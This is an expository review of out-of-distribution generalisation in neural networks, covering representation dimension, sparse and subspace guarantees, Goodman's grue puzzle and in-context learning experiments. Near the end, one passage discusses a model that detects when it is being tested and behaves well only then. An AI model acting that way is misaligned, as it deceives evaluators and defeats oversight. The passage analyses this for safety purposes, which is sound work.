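The prediction was right for the first two architectures and wrong for the third, a large vision transformer. Overall, it was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time.

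Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%), almost as many as the prediction based on dimension. The comparisons cover 14 architectures, and the prediction differed from this simpler rule only for Wide ResNet-50, so its whole advantage comes from that architecture. For the three vision transformers, the prediction was right in only 12 of 27 comparisons.

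Chou and colleagues also report limits to the relation. On corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 images, where the classes stay the same, ID accuracy was the best predictor. This agrees with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found for shifts such as artificial fog. Untrained networks have very high-dimensional representations and generalise poorly, so higher dimension is a good sign only among trained networks with similar ID accuracy.

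A plausible explanation is that low-dimensional representations have lost information that the training task did not need. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can ignore the differences between breeds. Ignoring them does not hurt its ID accuracy and may not matter for foggy pictures of cats and dogs, but it would leave little information for a linear probe to identify breeds.

*Generalizable Representation Geometry for Grating Stimuli in Primary Visual Cortex* (2025) recorded how neurons in the visual cortex of mice respond to striped patterns at different angles. A decoder trained on a limited range of angles also worked on angles outside that range. How well the decoder generalised correlated with both the dimension and the curvature of the neural responses. The abstract does not give the direction of either correlation, so it does not show whether lower dimension went with better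 generalisation. PredNet, an artificial network trained to predict the next frame of natural videos, developed a similar geometry.

The test uses new values of a familiar variable, whereas Chou and colleagues tested on new classes. *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* compares artificial networks by how well they predict the brain's responses to images not used to fit the predictions. Networks with higher-dimensional representations tended to predict better.

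### Changing the dimension directly

A correlation between dimension and accuracy across networks may arise because something else affects both. In the PyTorch comparison, the newer weights often came from training changes such as label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less confident. Such a change could compress the classes and harm transfer through separate mechanisms.

The participation ratio cannot by itself determine how accurate a network is. Rescaling the last hidden representation so that every direction has the same variance raises the ratio to its maximum. If the output layer is adjusted to cancel the rescaling, the network still gives exactly the same answer to every input, ID or OOD. So if the ratio predicts accuracy, it must be because it reflects something else about what the network has learned.

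Several experiments have deliberately changed dimension, but most also changed something else. Pope and colleagues replaced pixels in CIFAR-10 images with random noise of between 256 and 2,560 dimensions. With k = 5, the estimated dimension rose from 28 to 197, and networks generally needed more training images to reach a given error. However, the noise also covered parts of the pictures. Their experiment with the image generator isolates dimension better, although letting more of the generator's random inputs change also makes the pictures more varied.

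*Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* changed the representation instead of the data, by narrowing the third layer of a six-layer network from 100 units to 10. This lowered the representation's dimension but raised an upper bound on how sharply the output can change with the input, and the gap between training and test error did not shrink consistently.

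Yadav claims to show causation in both directions, but neither of the two experiments establishes this. In the first, adding noise to the representations lowered accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94. Noise destroys information, and if it is equally strong in every direction, it also raises the participation ratio, which would predict higher accuracy under Yadav's own correlation between participation ratio and accuracy. In the second, removing the directions with the least variance, while keeping 95% of the total variance, changed accuracy by an average of 0.03 percentage points. This shows that some directions can be removed with almost no effect on accuracy.

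These intervention experiments measured ID performance. Chou and colleagues leave interventions on geometry to future work, but they cite a 2023 paper by Jiachen Zhu and others that comes closer to testing the effect on OOD performance. It found that training networks to have varied and uncorrelated features improved OOD performance in image and video classification. Such training tends to spread variance more evenly and so raise the participation ratio. But it also changes which features a network learns, and the improvement may come from those features.

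## Guarantees when the answer depends on few directions

Aaronson and colleagues prove a guarantee for shifted data based on the number of input features or directions that the answer depends on. Their theorems formalise the idea that a change in the input is harmless if neither the model's rule nor the correct rule uses the part that changes. This number is different from the dimension of a network's representations, which sometimes correlates with the network's accuracy, but that correlation guarantees nothing about shifted data.

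### Grue with two features

The argument starts from Goodman's puzzle. Every emerald examined so far supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" (green until some future date and blue thereafter). Goodman asked why we treat only one of these statements as a reasonable basis for prediction. This differs from David Hume's older problem of how we can justify predictions about the future at all.

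Aaronson and colleagues model the grue puzzle with two features, the time t and the kind of stone e. Let t be 0 before the date and 1 after it, let e be 0 for an emerald and 1 for a sapphire, and let the output be 0 for green and 1 for blue. The ordinary rule is then f(t, e) = e. The grue rule is f(t, e) = t XOR e, which makes emeralds blue and sapphires green after the date. The two rules agree on all observations so far, because these have t = 0. But the ordinary rule uses one feature and the grue rule uses two, so a learner that prefers rules with fewer features chooses the ordinary one.

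This solution depends on taking t and e as the basic features. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, shows that this difficulty is general, because anyone can define a new symbol Ξ that turns a whole theory, however contrived, into the single statement Ξ = 0. Counting a theory's assumptions therefore means little until the vocabulary is fixed. Scorzato proposes requiring a list of the quantities taken as directly measurable in the theory. Each must allow measurements with a central value and one unbroken range of error around it, which Ξ generally does not. According to Scorzato, no solution to Goodman's riddle is widely accepted.

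Aaronson and colleagues assume that we perceive the world through distinguished features, such as visual and auditory channels. For a neural network, the obvious candidates are its input coordinates, but a developer chooses these and could have chosen others.

### The theorem for sparse rules

A rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n input features. The number of examples needed to learn such a rule depends on the VC dimension of the class of rules, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules that assign 1 to every number above some cut-off and 0 to the rest has a VC dimension of one, because it can give a single point either label but cannot assign 1 to the lower of two points and 0 to the higher.

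Suppose the correct rule f is k-sparse and applies some function from a class H_k to its k features. The learner draws m examples from the training distribution P and picks any rule h of the same kind that labels them all correctly. Let A contain every feature that f or h uses, which is at most 2k features. If

m ≥ C · (VCdim(H_k) + k log n)/ε · log(1/(δε)),

where C is a constant, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule h has an error of at most ε on every test distribution Q that gives the features in A the same joint distribution as P does. The other features may change in any way. The proof is short:

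1. By a classical theorem of Blumer and colleagues from 1989, this many examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every rule in the class that fits them all disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from P.
2. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features in A, because neither rule uses any others.
3. Those features have the same joint distribution under P and Q, so h and f disagree equally often under both.
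4. Since f gives the correct labels under Q as well, the error of h under Q is at most ε.

The term k log n arises because the learner doesn't know which features matter. There are at most n^k ways to choose k features, and the logarithm of that number is k log n. This term adds few examples even when n is large. Suppose all features are binary and the correct rule depends on two of them. Each pair of features allows 16 rules, so with 1,000 features there are at most about 8 million rules. A rule that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs fits m random examples with probability below 0.99^m. With about 2,050 examples, the chance that any of the 8 million rules is this bad and still fits is at most 1%. With a million features, about 3,430 examples are enough.

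The guarantee holds simultaneously for every rule that fits the examples, so the learner doesn't have to know which features f uses. But the set A depends on h, so different choices of h give guarantees for different test distributions.

Matching the distribution on the features of the true rule f alone would not be enough. If f is x₁, the learned rule h is x₁ XOR x₂, and x₂ is 0 throughout training and 1 throughout testing, then h is wrong on every test input even if the distribution of x₁ never changes, as with the red and yellow pixels. Matching on the features of h alone would not be enough either. If the true rule is instead x₁ XOR x₂, a learner that prefers sparse rules will pick x₁ and be wrong on every test input. A preference for sparse rules therefore helps only if the true rule is sparse, which may be impossible to tell from the training data.

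The joint distribution of the features has to match between training and test, and matching each feature's distribution separately is not enough. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are binary and each is 0 half the time in both training and test, but they are always equal in training and always different at test. If the label is x₁, a learner that predicts x₂ makes no errors in training but gets every test example wrong.

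### Partial overlap and imperfect labels

An exact match between P and Q is unlikely in practice, so Aaronson and colleagues replace it with a minimum overlap. For events E that concern only the features in A, they use the weight ratio

ρ(ε) = the smallest value of P(E)/Q(E) over all events E with Q(E) ≥ ε.

(Strictly, it is the greatest lower bound of these values.) The ratio is 1 if the distributions match on A, and 0 if some event with probability at least ε at test never occurs in training.

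If ρ(ε) is at least r, a rule with error ε or more on the test distribution has error at least rε on the training distribution. The learner therefore needs enough examples to push the training-distribution error below rε, so rε replaces ε in the sample bound. In the earlier example, night photographs made up 2% of P and half of Q. If nothing else changes and the features in A distinguish night from day, the weight ratio is 0.04. A test error of 1% then requires an error of 0.04% under P, and so at least 25 times as many examples.

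Sparsity also helps because the overlap tends to shrink as A grows. Suppose several independent binary features are each 1 with probability 25% in training and 50% at test. The ratio of training to test probability is 0.5 for one feature being 1, 0.125 for three features all being 1, and about 0.001 for ten. The ten-feature event has a probability of only 0.1% at test, so it matters only when the target error is very low, but in general guarantees are harder to get when the rules use many features.

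When no rule in the class fits perfectly, for instance because some labels are wrong, the guarantee becomes

err_Q(h) ≤ (opt + λ)/r + ε,

for a rule h that makes as few training errors as possible. Here opt is the lowest error under P of any rule in the class, and λ is the lowest sum of training and test error that a single rule achieves, as in Ben-David's bound. The required number of examples now grows like 1/(r²ε²).

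This version is much weaker. If the best rule has an error of 10% under both distributions and the overlap is perfect, opt is at most 10% and λ may be 20%, so the bound on test error could be as high as 30%. On Colored MNIST, where earlier bounds also failed, the class containing only the colour and shape rules has opt = 0.15 and λ = 0.5. Colour and shape disagree on 32.5% of training images and 70% of test images, which gives a weight ratio of 0.46. The bound on test error is therefore 1.4, which is useless because error cannot exceed 1.

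### Replacing features with directions

A rule can depend on every input and still be simple. For example, whether a small colour image is brighter than some level depends on all 3,072 of its numbers, but only through their sum, which corresponds to one direction in the input space. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to rules of the form f(x) = g(Wx), where W is a matrix with k rows. They call these rules subspace juntas, after "junta", the term in theoretical computer science for a function that depends on few of its inputs.

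If the correct rule is g*(W*x) and the learned rule is g(Wx), A is now the span of the rows of W and W*, which has at most 2k dimensions. The proof works almost unchanged because removing the part of x perpendicular to A changes neither Wx nor W*x, so it does not change whether the rules agree. If the projections of the training and test data onto A have the same distribution, the rules disagree equally often on both. The weight ratio and the version for imperfect labels also extend to this case.

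The number of relevant directions does not depend on the choice of linear coordinates. If we rotate or stretch the input space with an invertible matrix M, so that x′ = Mx, the rule becomes g(WM⁻¹x′), and WM⁻¹ still has k rows. The sparse theorem depends instead on the number of features the rule uses, which a rotation could increase from one to all of them.

This extension makes the number of directions a worse guide to simplicity, so it does not solve Goodman's puzzle. In the two-feature model, t + e can be 0, 1 or 2, and the grue rule gives "blue" exactly when the sum is 1. The grue rule therefore depends on a single direction, just like the ordinary rule, so preferring fewer directions no longer leads a learner to avoid it. The theorem remains correct, but it gives no guarantee for a learner that picks the grue rule, because the two rules together span both dimensions and t differs between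 training and test.

The same trick works for any number of binary features. If we multiply the first by 1, the second by 2, the third by 4 and so on, and add up the results, every possible input gets a different total. Any rule then depends on just this one direction if g can be an arbitrary function, so the preference has to come at least partly from limits on g. In the grue example, the ordinary rule needs one cut-off along its direction, whereas the grue rule needs two.

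### The square wave

Limiting the VC dimension of the functions g is not enough, as Aaronson and colleagues show with a counterexample in which g is one fixed function. Their g is a square wave, with g(z) equal to 1 if rounding z down gives an odd number and 0 otherwise. A class with a single function has a VC dimension of zero, since it cannot give any point both labels. But the rules g(w·x), where w can be any unit vector in two or more dimensions, have an infinite VC dimension.

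To see why, place m points along one axis at distances 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2^m, and choose any labels for them. Use the labels in order as the digits of a binary fraction, and choose w so that the cosine of its angle with the axis equals that fraction. For the labels 1, 0, 1, the fraction is 0.101 in binary, or 0.625. The three values of w·x are then 1.25, 2.5 and 5, which round down to 1, 2 and 5. These are odd, even and odd, so g gives 1, 0 and 1. Each doubling of the distance moves the binary digits one place to the left, so the next label determines whether the rounded-down number is odd.

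One direction is therefore enough to fit any labels on arbitrarily many points, so no finite number of examples satisfies the theorem's condition. The same problem can arise without a function that jumps. Aaronson and colleagues cite known examples of two-layer networks with infinite VC dimension that have just two units in the first layer and smooth, bounded, increasing activation functions.

Their repair is to require g to be semi-algebraic. Such a function combines the answers to q yes-or-no questions by a fixed logical formula, and each question is whether a polynomial of degree at most ℓ is positive. The answer can change only a limited number of times along a line, which excludes the square wave. The class still includes classifiers built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If B is the number of coefficients in a polynomial of degree ℓ in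 k variables,

VCdim ≤ 2(kn + qB) · log₂(12q(ℓ + 1)).

The rule has kn + qB adjustable values, made up of the kn entries in W and B coefficients for each of the q polynomials. For images with 3,072 numbers, two relevant directions and ten quadratic polynomials, the bound is about 105,000. The general bound for semi-algebraic rules, which does not use the fact that only two directions matter, exceeds a billion.

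However, not knowing which directions matter adds about kn to the bound, or 6,144 in this example before the other factors, whereas not knowing which features matter added only k log n to the sparse bound, or about 16. Aaronson and colleagues show that growth in proportion to n is unavoidable, because even rules with a single direction and a single cut-off at zero have a VC dimension of n. Depth can increase the bound further. Each extra layer of a ReLU network can double the number of times its answer alternates along a line, so q may grow exponentially with depth. A deep network can therefore match a long stretch of the square wave even though the network is semi-algebraic.

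### Predicting income in Texas

Aaronson and colleagues also tested whether sparser models perform better under a real distribution shift. Using the 2024 American Community Survey, they trained models to predict whether a person in California earned more than $50,000 and tested them on people in Texas. They kept only people in the 30 occupations most common in California, which left 81,451 Californians and 58,797 Texans.

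The standard version of this task has ten features, such as age, education and working hours. The experiment added features from four other tasks based on the same survey, to test whether a model would rely on irrelevant ones. Giving each value of a categorical feature its own column produced 711 columns in total, 287 of them from the standard ten features.

They fitted logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the columns into a probability, with an L1 penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, and a stronger penalty leaves fewer columns in use. They tried 17 strengths and fitted each on five random splits of the California data. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy averaged over the two income groups.

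| Columns in use | Held-out Californians | Texans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% | 0.7 |
| 52 | 86.7% | 86.1% | 0.7 |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% | 0.7 |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% | 1.2 |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% | 2.3 |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% | 4.8 |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% | 10.3 |

Accuracy in Texas peaked at about 102 columns and then fell by more than nine points, while accuracy on held-out Californians hardly changed. A developer with data only from California would not have noticed the loss. Up to 102 columns, however, sparser models were no more robust, since adding columns raised accuracy about equally in both states and the gap stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 points.

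How much sparsity helps in practice depends on which model the sparse one is compared with. The model with the highest accuracy on held-out Californians, 87.73%, used about 449 columns and scored 86.2% in Texas, so ordinary tuning on California data would have come within 0.6 points of the best Texas result. The largest losses occurred only when the penalty was very weak. A developer who chose the sparsest model within 0.2 points of the best Californian accuracy would have picked the one with 102 columns.

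A weaker penalty allows larger weights as well as more of them, so the number of columns may not have caused the losses. Between the two weakest penalties, the number of columns rose only from about 701 to 702, but accuracy in Texas fell from 79.0% to 77.3%. Larger weights are a likely explanation. The encoding also contributed to the shift, because Aaronson and colleagues dropped categories that occurred only in Texas. A person in such a category has zeros in every column for that feature.

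To connect the result to their theory, they compared how often each value in a column occurred in the two states. Once models used more than about 100 columns, the most-shifted of those columns differed more between the states, and accuracy in Texas began to fall at roughly the same point. But they point out that this comparison checks one column at a time, while the theorem concerns the joint distribution of all the relevant features. They also do not know which features the correct rule uses, so they present the result only as an association between sparsity and OOD accuracy.

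The numerical guarantee would be weak here even with perfect overlap. If the best rule of this kind errs on about 12% of people in each state, the version of the guarantee for imperfect labels bounds the error at 36%. The actual error in Texas was about 13% with 102 columns.

### Applying the theorems to a trained network

A developer with unlabelled inputs from the new setting can check whether the features that h uses have shifted, but not the features that f uses, because f is unknown. If f uses at most two of 711 features and h uses two known ones, the developer could in principle check every possibility by comparing the distributions on about 251,000 sets of four features. If f and h use directions instead of features, there are infinitely many possibilities. The developer would also have to assume that the rule linking inputs to labels has not changed.

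The theorems apply to any suitable rule that fits the data, however the learner found it, but they do not show how to find one. Trying every set of five features out of 711 would mean fitting about 1.5 trillion models. Aaronson and colleagues list finding explicit algorithms for recovering the relevant subspace as an open problem. The L1 penalty in their experiment is a practical substitute, but it is not guaranteed to find the sparsest rule that fits.

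The theorems also don't show that ordinary training leads networks to sparse rules. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) criticises a similar gap in explanations of in-distribution generalisation. Networks often generalise well despite fitting their training data perfectly, and many researchers attribute this to a bias towards simple models. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the classical theorems are about the simplicity of a whole class of models. They argue that no theorem connects generalisation to what researchers now count as simplicity in an individual model, such as small weights.

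Like other classical results, the sparse theorem applies to every rule in a restricted class that fits the data. It would justify a learner that searches only among sparse rules. An ordinary network can also represent rules that use every input, so applying the theorem to it requires separate evidence that training has produced a sparse rule. With that evidence, the gap would be smaller than for properties such as small weights. The developer would not have to fix k in advance, because the classical theory can cover the classes for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on at once with modestly more examples. The sparsity of the correct rule would still be an assumption about the world.

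The evidence would also have to show that the network's output never depends on the other features. The theorem lets those features change without limit, and a weight of 0.001 on one of them adds 1,000 to the output if that feature rises by a million. Training can leave such a weight in place, as in He, Tsai and Ward's earlier example of a feature that is always zero in the training data.

For images, it is also unclear which features to count. A cat can appear anywhere in a photograph, so whether the photograph contains one is unlikely to depend on a few pixels or a few weighted sums of pixels. It might depend on a few features in a later layer of a network, but the network learns those features in training. It may discard information that the correct answer depends on, as in the earlier example of the faint shadow on an X-ray. Then f is not a function of the learned features, and a perfect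 match on them gives no guarantee.

In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk that preceded the paper, Aaronson explains why such theorems would matter for AI safety. A company will presumably release only models that behave well in testing, so the question is whether they will continue to behave well after release. Aaronson considers this a problem of OOD generalisation, and mentions sparsity and the maximum-margin principle as possible explanations of the successes so far. A maximum-margin classifier leaves the widest possible gap between its boundary and the training points. The paper leaves the role of margins open.

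The grue model fits this concern closely, because a model that can tell whether it is being tested has a feature with one value throughout testing and another after release, like t before and after Goodman's date. If the model behaves well only when it detects a test, it is using this feature, so A includes it and the theorem gives no guarantee. To apply the theorem, a company would have to show that the model's behaviour does not depend on any sign of being tested, which good behaviour in tests cannot show.

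Even a network that ignores everything irrelevant has a guarantee only where the training data cover the relevant directions. Elsewhere, error can grow, as experiments on in-context learning show. In this setting, a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) trained a transformer on tasks from a single direction and found that its error grew with the angle between that direction and that of the test tasks.

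## Why covering a subspace can be enough for unseen tasks

Aaronson and colleagues' guarantees require the training and test data to overlap in the relevant directions, but another argument from low-dimensional structure does not. If training covers the parts of a task separately, a model may solve tasks that combine them, even if every such combination had zero probability in training. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple model of in-context learning.

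### In-context regression as one projected gradient step

In their setting, each prompt contains m examples of the form y = w·x, possibly with noise, followed by a new input for which the model has to predict y. The task vector w has d coordinates and changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples. Each input x is random, with d independent coordinates of variance 1.

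In training, the task vectors come from a subspace of r dimensions and have variance 1 in each of them. At test time, they come from another r-dimensional subspace, tilted by an angle θ. (Kwon and colleagues also give the tasks a tiny variance in every other direction and then let it shrink to zero.)

The model is a transformer reduced to a single layer of linear attention. An attention layer compares the new input with each example in the prompt and adds up the examples' answers, weighted by the results of the comparison. Ordinary attention uses a function called softmax to make the weights positive and add up to 1. Linear attention omits this step, so the prediction for a new input x is

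ŷ = (1/m) · Σᵢ (xᵀA xᵢ) yᵢ = x · Av, where v = (1/m) · Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

Training determines the matrix A. The vector v comes from fitting a linear regression to the prompt's examples with one step of gradient descent from zero weights. It gets close to the true task vector w when there are many examples, but a short prompt adds random errors in every direction. The training tasks all lie in one subspace, so anything in v outside that subspace must be error, and the best A removes it. As prompts get longer, A approaches a projection onto the subspace, and the prediction approaches x · Aw.

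The same projection causes errors when the test tasks are tilted. It keeps a share cos θ of each task vector and discards a perpendicular part of size sin θ. Each of the r dimensions contributes sin²θ to the expected squared error, so even with unlimited examples the error is

r sin²θ + σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. If the angles differ between dimensions, r sin²θ becomes the sum of the separate sin² terms.

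The prompt contains enough information to avoid this error, since ordinary least squares recovers any 20-dimensional task vector exactly from 20 noiseless examples. The model fails because it has learned to discard some of that information.

### Training on two subspaces

Kwon and colleagues then draw each training task from one of two orthogonal subspaces, chosen at random. No training task combines the two, so the tilted subspaces between them still have zero probability under the training distribution. But A now projects onto the span of both, which has 2r dimensions and contains every tilted subspace. With long prompts, the projection therefore loses no part of any test task. The table gives the limiting error for r = 5 without noise.

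| Angle θ | Trained on one subspace | Trained on two orthogonal subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 30° | 1.25 | 0 |
| 45° | 2.5 | 0 |
| 60° | 3.75 | 0 |
| 90° | 5 | 0 |

The correct answers have a variance of 5, so at 90° the model trained on one subspace does no better than always answering zero.

A simpler explanation for why combinations work is that a linear-attention model's prediction is linear in the answers yᵢ. For the same inputs, the answers for the task w₁ + w₂ are the sums of the answers for w₁ and w₂, so the prediction is also the sum of the two predictions. A model that is right about both tasks is therefore right about their combination.

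Covering more subspaces requires longer prompts, because the model removes less of the random error in v. For K orthogonal subspaces, the error stays below σ² + δ if the prompts have more than

(K(r + σ²) + 1) · (r/δ − 1)

examples in training and at least as many at test. With r = 5, no noise and δ = 0.05, which is 1% of the variance of the answers, this means more than 1,089 examples for two subspaces and 5,049 for ten. A single gradient step is a slow way to learn a regression that least squares could solve exactly with as many examples as there are dimensions.

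A model trained on one subspace can also learn the missing directions later. Kwon and colleagues prove that low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a low-rank matrix to a trained model's weights, can extend the model's coverage to both subspaces. A matrix of rank r is enough, because only r directions are missing. In their experiments, gradient descent found the adaptation that the theory predicts.

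The theorem assumes the distribution of the inputs x stays the same. When Kwon and colleagues shift the inputs instead of the tasks, the errors can be far larger. If the training inputs have a variance of only 0.01 in some directions, the model learns to compensate by magnifying those directions a hundredfold. If the test inputs then vary mainly in those directions, with a variance of about 1, the squared error is roughly 10,000 times the variance of the correct answers.

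### GPT-2, cosines and polynomials

To check that the results do not depend on linear attention, Kwon and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2, a standard transformer with softmax attention, from scratch on the same regression problems. They used five-dimensional subspaces of a 20-dimensional space and prompts of 150 examples. With two training subspaces, the error fell almost to zero at every angle as the prompts got longer. With one, the error levelled off at the values that the formula for linear attention predicts.

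They also replaced linear functions with cosines. The network received points from a curve and had to predict the curve's height at a new position x between 0 and 1. When trained only on multiples of cos(πx), it did worse on test curves that contained more of cos(2πx) or cos(3πx). When each training curve was a multiple of one of the three cosines, the error was negligible for all mixtures of them, even though the network had never trained on a mixture. The same happened with three Hermite polynomials, which are proportional to x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x.

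Each of these curves is a mixture of three known cosines, so it is a linear function of the three cosine values. As in the linear problem, the network has to find a task vector, here with three coordinates.

Kwon and colleagues suggest that many reported successes of in-context learning on OOD tasks occur because the training tasks span the space that contains the test tasks. They reran an example from earlier work in which the training and test tasks had different variances but both varied in all five dimensions of the space. The error approached zero despite the change in distribution.

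### Additive models

Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, prove a related result for ordinary prediction, with no prompts involved. Their models have the form

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … ,

where each fᵢ can be any function of its own feature or group of features. The distribution of each feature stays about the same between training and test, but the joint distribution may change a great deal, and may include combinations that never occurred in training.

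Suppose the training data contain three kinds of flat in equal numbers. Those with neither a balcony nor a garden cost €200,000, those with only a balcony cost €220,000, and those with only a garden cost €250,000. If the price is additive, a flat with both must cost €270,000. Now suppose a third of the flats in the test set have both and the rest have neither. The marginals match, because a third of the flats in each set have a balcony and a third have a garden, but the training set contains no flats with both.

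Dong and Ma also require the covariance of the features to be well-conditioned, which means that no combination of them may be nearly constant in training. If every training flat had either both features or neither, the data could not separate the value of a balcony from that of a garden. For two yes-or-no features with a correlation of ρ in training, a short calculation shows that the squared error of an additive model can grow by a factor of at most 2/(1 − |ρ|). In the example, ρ is −0.5 and this bound is 4. At a correlation of 0.9 the bound is 20, and it grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

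The theorem of Aaronson and colleagues gives no guarantee for the flats, because flats with both features make up a third of the test distribution but never appear in training. Dong and Ma do not need overlap because they assume the features do not interact. XOR breaks this assumption. It gives 0, 1 and 1 for the three kinds of flat in the training set, so an additive model would predict 2 for a flat with both features, but the correct answer is 0. Dong and Ma call their assumptions stylised.

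### A shared subspace between attention layers

A transformer can also apply a rule to new material by combining two simpler operations. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (Song, Xu and Zhong, 2024) studies this with a copying task. A sequence of symbols contains a segment such as A B C, then other symbols, then A B again, and the model should continue with C.

In one experiment, small transformers were trained on sequences of 64 symbols in which a segment of 10 to 19 symbols appeared twice. Some symbols were much more common than others. In the OOD test, all symbols were equally common and the repeated segment had 25 symbols. A transformer with one attention layer learned only which symbols were common. One with two layers did the same at first, but after about 2,000 training steps its errors fell abruptly on both the ID and OOD sequences.

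By then, the two layers had divided the work:

1. In the first layer, each position attends to the position before it and stores a record of the symbol there. The position of the first C therefore holds a record of B.
2. When the model reaches the second B, the second layer searches for a position that holds a record of B. It finds the first C and copies it.

Researchers call the part of the second layer that performs this search an induction head. The search works only if the second layer reads from the directions in which the first layer writes. Song and colleagues compared the ten main directions on each side and found that the two sets were almost unrelated early in training, then became closely aligned at about the same time as the OOD errors fell. Because the search only checks whether two symbols match, it works for rare symbols as well as common ones. Variety in the training data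 mattered here too. When the repeated segments came from a fixed pool of fewer than 740, the model did not learn the rule within 20,000 steps, though it could memorise small pools.

Song and colleagues then looked for such a shared subspace in pretrained language models, including GPT-2 and several models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. They estimated it from the directions that the induction heads read, keeping 50 dimensions for GPT-2 and a twentieth of all dimensions for the others. They then edited a quarter of the attention heads and tested the models on copying random symbols. Accuracy fell heavily when the edited heads could not use the subspace in their comparisons, but only slightly when they could use nothing else. The stronger evidence is that the models could still copy with a twentieth of the dimensions, since blocking the directions that induction heads read should disrupt copying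 anyway.

They also removed whole induction heads. One task was to sort words into categories such as sports and plants after a few examples. Removing 50 induction heads did little harm when the categories had their normal names, but accuracy dropped considerably when arbitrary symbols replaced the names. On school-level maths problems, the heads mattered both with familiar wording and when strings such as "@%" replaced the names of people and objects.

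| Model and problems | All heads | 250 induction heads removed | 250 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 59% | 1% | 50% |
| Llama 2 70B, symbol version | 87% | 10% | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 89% | 51% | 87% |
| Llama 3 70B, symbol version | 96% | 51% | 94% |

The maths results therefore do not show that induction heads have a special role on OOD inputs. Song and colleagues suggest that written-out reasoning needs induction heads to copy earlier results into later steps. They acknowledge that transformers may have other ways to combine operations, and they do not explain why the shared subspace forms.

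This subspace also differs from the one in Kwon and colleagues' theorem because it consists of directions in the network's internal vectors, through which one layer passes information to another, rather than directions in which the tasks vary.

### Failures within the span

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that a transformer can fail even on tasks within the span of its training tasks. They used task vectors of length 1 in ten dimensions, which form the surface of a sphere. The training tasks covered the cap of that sphere within an angle φ of a fixed direction.

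Networks similar to GPT-2 did well over the whole sphere only when φ was at least about 120°, although even a narrow cap spans all ten dimensions, so spanning the space was not enough. With smaller caps, they did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Above 120°, they solved even tasks on the opposite side of the sphere, up to 60° from the nearest training task. With noisy answers, the threshold was about 135°.

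The share of tasks missing from training does not seem to determine where the change occurs. The change came at around 120° in both three and ten dimensions, although a cap of that size covers 75% of the sphere in three dimensions and about 94% in ten.

The number of training tasks also affected generalisation. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks on between 4 and 2,048 distinct tasks. With few tasks, the networks did badly even on new tasks from the same cap. With many tasks from a narrow cap, they generalised only within it. They needed many tasks from a wide cap to generalise everywhere.

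Linear attention cannot fail in this way on the opposite side of the sphere. Replacing w with −w flips the sign of every answer in the prompt and of the prediction, so the model is exactly as accurate on −w as on w. GPT-2 does not have this symmetry built in. Kwon and colleagues would not have seen the difference, because their training tasks included w and −w equally often.

Even for linear attention, coverage is a matter of degree. If the training tasks have a total variance of 5 and the prompts contain 200 noise-free examples, the best model recovers 97% of a task's component along a direction with variance 1, but only about 29% along a direction with variance 0.01. Both directions are within the span of the training tasks, but the model shrinks its estimate along the weaker one as if most of it were error.

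Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derive a formula for the error of linear attention under any mismatch between training and test tasks, in the limit of many dimensions. The formula gives a measure of misalignment that is high when the test tasks rely on directions that were weak in training. This measure predicted which test tasks were hard for a small softmax transformer, with a rank correlation of 0.99, though two simpler measures reached 0.98 and 0.96. Adding more distinct training tasks can increase the error when training and test tasks are poorly aligned. When there are few training tasks, concentrating them in fewer directions than the test tasks use can help.

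Combinations of different types of function are a more serious problem for the claim that the span is enough. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a transformer on prompts that came from either a straight line or a sinusoid. It predicted both well, but on weighted sums of the two, its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated and erratic when both contributed substantially. These sums are within the span of the training functions, just like Kwon and colleagues' mixtures of cosines.

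Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, report similar behaviour. They trained GPT-2 models on linear functions, quadratic functions or small ReLU networks. Given examples from a different class, a model made nearly the same predictions as a function from its own training class fitted to those examples. A model trained on linear functions, for instance, fitted a linear function to quadratic data. A model trained on all three classes did about as well on each new kind of function as the best of the three specialised models. This included sums of a linear and a quadratic function, so the model seems to have chosen one class instead of adding two.

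If every training prompt comes from one class, a model that first identifies the class and then fits a function within it needs fewer examples than one that allows for every combination. Linear attention cannot choose a class this way, because its prediction for a sum is always the sum of its predictions. GPT-2 could have learned either to choose or to add, and in Kwon and colleagues' experiments it learned to add.

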